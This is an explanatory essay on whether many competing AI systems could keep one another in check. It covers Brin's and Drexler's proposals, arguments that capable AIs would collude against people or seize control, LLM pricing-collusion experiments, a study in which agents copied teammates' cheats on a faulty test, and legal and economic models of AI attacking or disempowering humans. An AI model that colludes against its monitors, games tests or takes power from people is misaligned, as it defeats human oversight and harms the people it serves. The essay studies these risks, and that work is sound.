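David Brin wants the main safeguard against powerful AI to be other AI systems, rewarded for exposing misconduct. Customers often can't see misconduct and officials are slow to react, but AI systems might notice it and respond quickly. If the supplier who accepted an invented price in the vending simulation had used a capable AI agent of its own, that agent might have caught the lie and, with a reward on offer, warned other suppliers.

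### Brin's plan

Brin's essay, WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, starts from history. He thinks only one method has ever restrained powerful people, which is to set them against one another in contests with rules, lawyer against lawyer and company against company. He calls this reciprocal accountability. For AI, it would work roughly like this:

1. Every AI system above a certain level of ability has a separate identity, with a record on one particular piece of hardware. The system can do most of its work elsewhere, but anyone can query the record to check who they are dealing with.
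2. People, companies and other AI systems refuse to do business with a system that has no such identity. Weaker systems need a stronger one to vouch for them.
3. A system that exposes another's misconduct earns memory, processing power or access to physical resources.
4. The accused system faces some kind of trial and can lose its identity, and its customers with it.

In 2023 Brin added that AI systems which grow and behave well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones, so that none outgrows its rivals. He admits this step could be tricky.

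The plan is attractive because nobody has to define every kind of misconduct in advance, and because the monitoring systems become more capable as the systems they monitor do. Libertarians should also like the boycott, which can spread without a law.

But a boycott wouldn't hurt a system that can steal what it wants instead of trading for it. The identity record shows which system is answering, but not whether that system has made an unregistered copy to do harm on its behalf. Brin leaves the design of the trial to others and says of the whole plan, "I don't know that it will work."

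He also thinks that AI systems can't be rivals while a corporation or a politburo controls them. None of the leading models of 2026 is free of such control, and a system that keeps its own rewards would need something like legal rights. In January, Brin (2026) wrote in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* that an AI can divide itself into separate units at any time but may struggle to keep them separate enough to compete sincerely.

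### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Collusion is cooperation between supposed rivals at the expense of a third party, and it would defeat Brin's plan. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent it. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) made the case for AI systems that answer questions, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) extended it to larger projects. Some models would propose plans and others would look for flaws. People would choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out, and further systems would monitor the results. People would not have to trust any single system, as long as the systems could not collude.

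Drexler lists the conditions that make a conspiracy easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| The plot works even if some refuse to join | One defector ruins it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages pass only through a few limited channels |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others do | Single decisions that the others can hardly observe |
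| Every system knows all this | Systems lack knowledge of their situation |

He argues that designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions on the right. A company that wants good answers will consult several dissimilar models, have other models criticise the results, and give each model only the information its task requires.

Drexler's argument is persuasive when a laboratory asks ten dissimilar models to check one safety proposal. An open market looks more like the left-hand column. There are few leading developers, they train their models in similar ways, and their agents can contact one another over the internet and interact repeatedly. The argument therefore supports using many AI systems under one careful designer more than Thesis B.

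### What mutual watching needs

Brin's and Drexler's proposals both depend on four things:

1. The watchers are truly independent of one another and of the systems they watch.
2. Misconduct leaves traces that another AI system can detect.
3. Reporting pays better than keeping quiet.
4. A person or institution can understand the report and act on it.

A group of watchers catches much more misconduct if its members make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of ten watchers notices half of all misconduct. If their mistakes are independent, together they will notice 99.9% of it, but if they are copies that always miss the same things, they will notice only half.

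More watchers also raise more false alarms. If each watcher wrongly accuses an honest system 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent watchers will do so about 40% of the time. Rewarding accusations makes this worse. Penalizing false ones helps, but it also discourages a watcher that has good grounds for suspicion but no proof from reporting it.

A wrongdoer can try to buy the watchers' silence. If the reward for reporting is $1 million and ten watchers know, bribing them all will cost at least $10 million, so misconduct that gains less than that isn't worth hiding. Such rewards could work well against fraud but would be much weaker against an attempt to seize power, where the prize might exceed any reward people could offer.

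People can easily act on an AI system's report about a rival when it points to something they can check, such as a hidden bank account. Acting is much harder if the system reports that the rival's chip design contains a secret flaw, the rival denies it, and no engineer can follow either explanation.

### Why rivals might side against people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who made the bet with Bryan Caplan about the end of the world, thinks such schemes will fail once AI systems are far more capable than people. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues along these lines:

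1. Very capable AI systems could reason about one another's code well enough to know whether a promise will be kept.
2. They could therefore make reliable deals without courts.
3. People can't check such promises, so they can't take part in the deals.
4. The AI systems would each gain more by cooperating with one another than by helping people against the rest.

In his example, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and people ask it to design tiny machines. A second AI, which secretly wants to fill the universe with paperclips, checks the designs. The designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design, even though the two systems want different things.

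Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion without requiring the systems to inspect one another. Ruthenis argues that some ways of reasoning are better than others, so very capable systems would all arrive at them independently. Each could then use its own conclusions to predict the others'. Since they would all do better by conspiring against humanity, each would expect the others to see this and join in.

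Human rivals have made deals of this kind. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, with no African representative present. Thirty years later several of them were at war with one another, but the war did not end colonial rule in Africa.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose n AI systems could seize control and share it equally, but only if none of them informs on the rest. Call the value of full control 1, the reward for informing R, and the chance that all the others stay silent q. A failed plot is worth nothing to the plotters. Joining pays better than informing when

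q / n > R.

If the reward for informing is worth 1% of full control, and successful plotters would split control equally, then each of two systems should plot when it sees more than a 2% chance that the other will stay silent. With twenty systems, the chance that all nineteen others stay silent has to exceed 20%. If each of the nineteen has an independent 90% probability of staying silent, that chance is about 14%, so informing is the better choice. If the probability is 95% each, the chance rises to about 38%, which makes plotting the better choice.

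Yudkowsky and Ruthenis give reasons to think q would be close to 1. Drexler's conditions are ways of keeping it low. Adding more systems helps because each plotter's share shrinks and there are more potential informers. But having more potential informers doesn't help if the systems can predict one another perfectly.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that this ability may come late. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) suggests that developers will tend to select AI systems for other skills, so the systems may take an unpredictable amount of time to learn to coordinate this closely. It presents the benefit to people as less certain. They could use the delay to make the next generation safer, with help from AI systems that can't yet coordinate, but only if they finished in time.

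Today's models are also difficult to verify because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret. A model normally can't inspect a rival whose developer keeps the weights secret. Even if it could, the inspection would not show whether the copy it examined was the one running. Open-weight models remove the obstacle of secrecy for both human auditors and other AI systems.

Ruthenis's argument doesn't show that AI systems that reason well would keep a bargain with one another. The stronger of two conspirators may conclude that it should betray the weaker once people are no longer in control. The weaker one, expecting this, might prefer to keep people in charge as referees. The argument also applies only to AI systems whose goals conflict with human control. If one system in twenty really wanted what people want, it would inform on the others without any reward, and that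 would be enough if a single informer could stop the plot.

Drexler needs only one arrangement that resists collusion, while his critics have to show that every arrangement fails, which they have not done. But everyone who runs a dangerous system would have to use the arrangement, and competing companies may not want to pay for it. The case that AI systems would collude is strong for systems that far surpass people and can verify one another's promises, but weak for the models on sale in 2026.

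### Faults that need no agreement

AI systems can also make the same mistake without colluding. Two models trained on much of the same text may overlook the same security hole, and rewarding them for reporting problems would not help because neither has detected it. A bias shared by every provider causes a similar problem in Collina and colleagues' theorem.

Adding more AI systems to monitor one another helps less when they share the same faults. If all the available models miss the same fifth of misconduct, even a thousand of them can catch at most 80% of it. Developers increase this overlap when they train their models on rivals' outputs or copy rivals' methods.

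Cutting off communication between models can stop ordinary collusion, but it doesn't fix a blind spot they share. Different training data would help with both problems, as would a different kind of checker, such as a conventional computer program or a human specialist. Experimenters can often distinguish the two problems by isolating the models. If the models still make the same mistakes on the same tasks, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation, unless they can coordinate without communicating, as Ruthenis expects of much more capable systems.

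### Prices that stay high without an agreement

The best evidence that AI systems will cooperate at other people's expense comes from experiments on pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two simulated firms that sold similar products, one agent per firm. Over 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was a computer. The agents could not send each other messages.

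Prices settled above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its own price. Adding a reminder to the agents' instructions that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units lowered prices considerably, but they stayed above the competitive level. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

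The agents' notes included concerns about price wars. To test whether these concerns affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which shrank over several rounds. Human cartels deter their members from undercutting one another in the same way.

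Each agent was responding to what the other did, so this was not a shared fault. Because the agents had agreed on nothing, a prosecutor would not have found a conspiracy in the usual sense. When a user asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, GPT-4 said no. Fish and colleagues also point out that when Andon Labs gave its agents other ways to communicate, models used them to collude.

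Drexler's conditions do quite well in a related experiment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave the pricing job to agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and varied one difference at a time:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
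| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one simple trial-and-error algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |

Collusion weakened when sellers had different goals, unequal information or different methods, and it nearly disappeared with five sellers. But prices rose when the number of sellers went from two to three, so a little more competition isn't always better. A gap in ability barely affected the price. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which gives less reason to hope that slightly weaker models will keep the leaders in check.

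The way a company sets up its agents also affects whether they keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied agents selling identical goods, for which standard theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that saw their rival's past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits, and revised their plans less often, moved their prices towards the competitive level when they faced each other. The set-ups differed in several ways at once, but the result fits Drexler's view that collusion is harder when systems can't observe one another.

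These experiments show that putting AI systems in competition doesn't by itself make them act as adversaries. They are weaker evidence about whether AI systems would protect one another from human overseers, because high prices gave both firms' owners the profit they had asked for, and nobody offered either agent a reward for exposing the other.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid studied agents that worked alongside one another rather than in competition. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

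When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, cheating spread without any agent having to persuade another. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Adding an AI reviewer did not prevent further cheating. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw them there also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may learn a method from the record as well as take it as a sign of approval. If so, publicising misconduct in order to punish it could also teach others how to do it.

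About 80% of the 20,111 agents were copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Copies are weak evidence about how rival models would treat one another, because they share training and tend to accept the same solutions. The same caution applies to OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The evaluation organisation METR found in August that the company's agents had cooperated in ways nobody had authorised. Rival companies' models may also share training data and habits, but their owners have more reason to want each other's misconduct exposed.

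Vaid also tested other models on a smaller scale. The other OpenAI models and two small open-weight models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is encouraging for Brin and Drexler, since a single model that behaves differently can break a chain of imitation, and Claude reported the fault without a reward. But buyers can't count on one developer's models always behaving this way. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

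Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings. Vaid placed one persistent cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first of the other agents cheated, 30% of them were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

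Those warnings came before anyone had approved the cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record showed no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if it was already recorded as accepted. A note that an audit had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying only from 96% to 68%. Brin's rewards for exposing misconduct would therefore do the most good if whoever approves the work received the reports before approving it.

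## Whether law and property would protect people among powerful AIs

Brin's plan depends on some AI systems siding with people, at least for a reward. Robin Hanson, who proposed extra damages for accidents that resemble a takeover, thinks people could be safe even among AI systems that don't care about them. He argues that those systems would need property law to deal with one another, and that the same law would cover people.

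### Law before shared values

Hanson made this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where most of the experts had agreed that future robots must have the right values. He pointed out that people choosing a country to live in care whether they can find work, buy things cheaply and keep what they own. They seldom ask what the inhabitants believe. His argument about AI runs like this:

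1. AI systems with different goals will want to trade and make contracts with one another, so they will need law to keep the peace.
2. The same law will protect what people own.
3. If AI systems broke that law to rob people, they would weaken it for themselves.
4. They will therefore leave people's property alone, whatever their goals are.
5. Good law therefore protects people better than an attempt to give AI the right values.

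Hanson explains premise 3 in *Chalmers Reply #2*, an answer to the philosopher David Chalmers. He wants courts to enforce contracts by which older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He argues that if such contracts became ordinary legal practice, our descendants would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining contract law in general. He concedes that this won't work in every scenario, but thinks it much easier than proving that an AI system and all its successors will keep benign values.

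Hanson pictures people and AI as business partners while AI is not vastly more capable than people. Later, people would have few skills to sell and would be more like retirees who have moved abroad and live on their savings. He expects that in a rich enough world those savings would buy "a comfortable if not central place", even if AI systems did not need human workers. But people would have to own something before their wages disappeared, and AI systems would have to keep recognising their ownership.

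Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, defends premise 3 at greater length. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, according to AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). His example is Alaska, whose private and state wealth totals about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. When the Bolsheviks seized industry and grain between 1918 and 1921, economic activity collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years.

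*Might law save us from uncaring AI* first supposes that AI systems with the power to take people's property would do so if it was worth more, after the cost of stealing it, than anything its owners might produce with it. Hanson and Assadi then add the damage that theft would do to everyone's confidence. Even if people owned 1% of all wealth, produced nothing and could be robbed at no cost, AI systems would lose by robbing them if the theft shrank the other 99% by slightly more than 1%. The smaller people's share, the less damage it would take to make the theft a mistake. But the theft does this damage only if AI systems regard theft from people as a warning to themselves.

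### Whether AI systems could keep the law for themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that law and property would protect people among powerful AIs. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking his hen's eggs. Two AI systems could likewise respect each other's holdings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to people. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and tell the human residents to obey them. They are confident that this arrangement would end, though they can't say how.

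AI systems may not need law among themselves. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that they could merge by combining their goals into a single set that one agent then pursues. If so, preserving today's legal institutions for their use would be futile. Assadi replies that either party could hide a back door in a successor they build together. This dispute, like the one over collusion, depends on how well AI systems will be able to verify one another's promises.

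Colonial history bears more directly on premise 3. The powers that met in Berlin in 1884 kept agreements with one another while taking land from Africans. Assadi answers that conquerors have seldom taken everything. The British did not confiscate all property in India, for example, and some royal houses there kept their lands until 1948. He also argues that robbing outsiders can hurt the robbers. When the American government expelled the Cherokees in the 1830s despite its treaties with them, other tribes had less reason to believe its offers, and its wars with those tribes got worse.

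That was a real loss, but the people who lost trust were other Native Americans. White settlers did not conclude that their own farms were in danger, and American property law went on to support an enormous economy. Similarly, under slavery, Southern courts enforced contracts between white people for generations, including contracts to sell enslaved people. Premise 3 requires insiders to fear that they will be next, and these cases suggest that they won't if everyone can easily tell who the insiders are.

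Assadi partly agrees. He thinks AI systems are more likely to rob people if a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs suddenly meets human society, and less likely if many kinds of AI join mixed organisations over time. In today's economy, a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon, although Amazon is far better at organising people and money. Gradual mixing seems the right condition, because if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and had lent each other money, AI systems could not cancel people's claims without hurting many other AI systems. Assadi puts the chance of a sudden jump in AI ability, driven by software improving itself, at 5% to 10%, but calls the evidence extremely noisy.

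Defenders of Hanson can add that AI systems go out of date too. The strongest model of one year will later face stronger ones, so it may benefit from a rule that protects weak owners. However, a rule that protected outdated AI systems would serve it equally well and could leave people out.

### Rights that are meant to make peace pay

Hanson relies on property ownership to protect people, while Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade. Under current law, an AI system is property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner will want to delete or retrain it, and the police will help the owner if it resists. A capable system that wanted to pursue its own goals would therefore have a reason to attack first.

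They model this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. They limit the game to moderately powerful AI, which might defeat humanity but could not be sure of doing so without heavy losses. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals, while an attack by the AI means disempowering or killing humans. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
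|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers don't matter, but their order reflects an assumption that it is much better to attack than to be attacked.

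Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down, but a right not to be deleted might. Suppose people still made the AI work for them but treated it well enough that obeying was worth 1,500 to it, compared with 1,000 for rebelling. If people got 3,500 from this arrangement, they would prefer it to leaving the AI alone.

Salib and Goldstein think such a peace would be fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it, so no version of the right would work. The AI would also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that cost them money.

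Trade is different because both sides gain from it. A company might offer an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for one such bargain:

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their word | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One cheats | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2, 2 |
| Both cheat | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without a court, each side does better by cheating, so neither would bother to bargain. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, each does better by keeping its word. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts can enforce small bargains, and these add up. At 3 per bargain, each side has earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 of them, which is more than it could get from a successful attack:

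| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The AI also needs property rights, or anyone could take its earnings. And it needs the right to sue people who damage it, since otherwise they could threaten it instead of making it offers. Salib and Goldstein see no clear case for giving it a vote.

Even with these rights, peace is only one of two stable outcomes. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems, because such a concession would show that people meant to trade.

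### When peace would stop paying

In the count of 1,667 bargains, a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each bargain is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade is worth 3,000 in total, and no number of bargains will bring it to 5,000. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per bargain. That is about 20% a year if the two sides trade daily, but only about 3% if they trade weekly.

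The same calculation applies to the risk that trade will end. If an AI saw a 0.1% chance, at each bargain, that machines would make its human partners useless, it would expect a payoff of only 3,000 from peace. The model also fixes the value of victory at 5,000, although an AI that seized people's land and factories could keep profiting from them.

A costly war can keep the peace even if trade is worth little. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40% to each, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. But an AI that was 99% sure of winning a war that would destroy 5% would expect about 94% from fighting. It would keep the peace only if people settled for 6% or less. (In a vastly richer world, 6% might still be plenty.)

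To deter AI from attacking people, they suggest an off switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since people can live without those chips more easily than AI can.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these findings concern people who could expect to remain useful to one another. Trade can also fail to prevent war between equals, as it did between Britain and Germany in 1914.

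Salib and Goldstein's use of contract and property may appeal to some libertarians, but it comes with a lot of regulation. They would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves or to keep their affairs private. The law might also require AIs to report how they use computing power and to share their weights, and punish violations with penalties far larger than the harm done. Their proposal therefore doesn't support Thesis A. It also doesn't depend on Thesis B, because it treats all AI systems as a single player.

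Developers might also complain that the state was confiscating their models. Assadi thinks the loss of ownership would have a good effect, because companies would have to train AI systems that chose to repay the cost of creating them, and only systems aligned with the developer would do so. This is in some tension with his main argument, since an AI that willingly handed over most of its wages would have less property to lose in a revolt.

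### What comparative advantage guarantees

Trade can keep the peace in the long run only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people may, even when AI is better at everything. They describe a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage, meaning she gives up less than Alice by doing the work.

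Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers. Salib and Goldstein say this depends on which resource the AI lacks. If it is short of chips, it can save some by hiring people, who don't need chips to live. But if it is short of energy, people compete with it for the same resource, and it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

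Comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that anyone can live on. Alice would never pay more than $500 for her tax return. If she could complete it in one second, she would pay at most 28 cents, and Betty could still have the comparative advantage. For AI, the limit on a person's pay is

the computing time an AI needs for the same work × the value of that computing time.

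If an AI can do an hour of human work in three minutes on a machine that costs $2 an hour, that work costs 10 cents, so a person who competes for it earns no more than 10 cents an hour.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade with people to become more valuable as AI improves, because the AI's time becomes more valuable. That happens only if AI improves faster at other work than at the work people do. An AI that became ten times faster at everything would earn ten times as much in an hour but need only a tenth of the time to replace a person, so the most it would pay that person would still be 10 cents. That limit would rise if chips were scarce and fall if they became cheaper.

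Whether somebody could live on 10 cents an hour depends on prices. AI might make food almost free, or it might raise the price of farmland by increasing demand for land for data centres and solar farms. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still have done some jobs at a lower opportunity cost than machines, but the work was worth less than their feed and stabling.

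Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them. A shareholder whose wages fall to 10 cents an hour may still be rich, since the technology that made labour cheap also made the shares valuable. This is the retirement Hanson describes, and for people with savings it is a good reply to the comparison with horses. But the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of the world's adults owned about 2% of its wealth, so most of them would have too little to retire on. Governments could tax owners and give everyone shares, but strict libertarians would call that theft, and voluntary gifts might not be enough.

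In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply cited comparative advantage and what economists call cost disease. As machines make some goods cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to whatever machines can't make cheaply, and if people still did that work, their share of income could even rise. Manufacturing, for example, shrank as a share of the economy as factories became more productive. This effect would not help people if AI could also do the remaining work cheaply.

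Some jobs, such as priest or footballer, may stay human because customers want a person to do them, even if a machine would be cheaper. But those customers need an income too. People in a town can keep money circulating by cutting one another's hair and teaching one another's children, but to buy medicine from an AI company, they have to sell or own something that outsiders want.

### How people could lose ground without any crime

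Property law protects people from theft, but it doesn't protect their share of the economy or their influence over the state. One reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined that trillions of AI systems might vote to remove oxygen from the air, because it corrodes metal, and compensate the people already alive. The same reader noted that hyperinflation could make old savings worthless. Either plan would be legal if lawmakers approved it.

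Other writers think people could lose ground even if AI systems never vote. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution can act on AI systems:

1. AI systems differ from one another.
2. Developers build new systems from older ones, so many traits persist.
3. Companies and armies copy the systems that help them win and abandon the rest.
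4. Systems that gain influence, deceive when it pays and avoid interference will often help their owners win.
5. Such systems will therefore become more common, even if nobody wants that result.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that this resembles the breeding of domestic animals more than evolution in the wild. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by choosing which animals would reproduce. Companies can likewise choose obedient AI, and have good reason to. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous.

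Their comparison answers premise 4 well as long as people choose the AI systems and can see what they are choosing. But breeders select animals for their own benefit. Someone who bred guard dogs would not select for kindness to strangers, and the owner of a vending machine likewise has no reason to replace an agent that lies to suppliers. Companies might also let AI systems choose other AI systems, because they could compare thousands of candidates in the time a manager takes to read one report.

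*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could happen to whole companies. Firms adopt software to advise managers, then let it replace them, up to the chief executive. Automated firms decide faster, so they outcompete the others and trade more and more with one another. By the time people realise that these firms are not working for humanity's benefit, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

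Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Critch's story seems to need AI systems that fail to pursue their owners' interests. An owner does not want to suffocate, and a well-aligned system would warn its owner long before the air ran out. This is a strong reply to the story's ending but a weaker one to the earlier steps, where each owner may gain by automating while the damage falls on everybody. Even after being warned, owners would still have to agree on a remedy, which is what makes externalities hard to solve.

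The best-known version of the argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without them. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did that work, governments and companies could ignore people with much less harm to themselves. Losing influence over one system would also make people lose influence over the others faster. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suited them, while AI-made media persuaded the public to accept the change.

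In a published comment on the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that this could happen if developers learned to align each AI system with its user at little extra cost. People would then have capable advisers to protect their interests. He was more worried that a small group of people would seize power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but give no formal model of how fast or how far it would go, so their paper is better evidence that the danger is possible than that it is likely.

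A pessimistic commenter on *Give AIs a stake in the future*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, could find few or no groups that kept their political power after losing all their economic power, and mentioned the European aristocracy. That example is also partly hopeful, because some descendants of Britain's great landowners are still among the country's richest people, even though the landowners lost most of their power over more than a century. Pensioners are another partial exception, because they have considerable political influence although most no longer work. But governments still depend on the labour of pensioners' children and grandchildren.

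### Whether owners and customers would stay in charge

Customers influence companies in proportion to what they spend. If AI-run firms bought mainly from one another, people would become a small part of the market. Companies serve small markets too, so people could still get good products, but people's preferences would no longer determine what most of the economy produced.

Owners have more direct control, since they can tell a company to pay them dividends or to keep a person in charge. Either instruction may slow the company's growth. Suppose people and independent AI systems each begin with half of all wealth and earn 10% a year. The AI systems reinvest everything, while people spend 4% of their wealth each year and reinvest the rest. After 50 years, people would own only about 14% of the total, even though nobody had stolen from them and they were about 18 times richer than when they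 began.

Libertarians could reasonably call that a success, but whether it is one depends partly on what people want to buy. With eighteen times as much money, they could buy far more of anything factories can produce, but possibly less land, because richer bidders want it too. Success also depends on whether wealth brings political power, since the owners of the other 86% could then change the law that protects people's 14%.

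People could avoid this decline by saving as much as the AI systems do. Christiano's essay *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) examines a general form of this idea, that people whose AI systems are aligned with them can copy any strategy other AI systems use to gain influence. In the example above, selection favours owners who reinvest, whether they are human or not. But people have to spend money on food, and an owner who spent as little as an AI system would get little benefit from being rich. Keeping a person in charge of the company is a similar disadvantage if rivals decide faster without one.

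Votes don't depend on wealth or saving, so they could protect people after their economic power had declined, as long as the state still answered to voters. Oil-rich governments are the closest existing comparison, because they can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens, and many of them are dictatorships. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund that the state manages on its citizens' behalf. This suggests that institutions can survive such wealth if they exist before it arrives. But Norway's government still relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show how a state would treat people whose labour it did not need.

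## Whether more developers means more or less danger

Property and votes can protect people among powerful AI systems only while no single company, government or system is strong enough to ignore both. That is one reason to want many developers, and another is that any one developer can fail. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter aimed at American policymakers, warns that a few closed models would become "single points of failure". *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a lone organisation would probably search its systems for faults less thoroughly than an industry would, and that a project which seemed about to take over the world might provoke rival powers into striking first.

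On the other hand, if one developer's mistake can kill everyone, each extra developer adds another chance of that mistake, and a careless developer could make it even if most of the others are careful.

### Adding up the risk

Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a disaster from which civilisation never recovers. With n developers, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

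| Developers | Chance of disaster if nobody stops one | Share the others must stop to match a single developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | |
| 5 | 10% | 80% |
| 20 | 33% | 95% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

Twenty developers are as safe as one only if they stop about 95% of one another's disasters, which cuts each developer's risk from 2% to 0.1%.

The total risk is lower if the developers' mistakes are related. In the extreme case, all twenty rely on the same flawed method, so either all of them fail or none do, and the chance of disaster is 2% again. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total for twenty is about 19%. But shared flaws make rescue less likely, because a developer whose system has the flaw cannot stop another developer's system.

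Developers also differ in how careful they are. Nineteen developers with a 0.1% risk each have a combined risk of 1.9%, and adding a twentieth with a 20% risk raises the total to 21.5%. If the nineteen then halved their own risks, the total would fall only to 20.8%, but if the careless developer halved its risk, the total would fall to 11.7%. Having only one developer would make the risk much lower only if that developer were a careful one. If the careless one won, the risk would be 20%, close to the 21.5% with all twenty.

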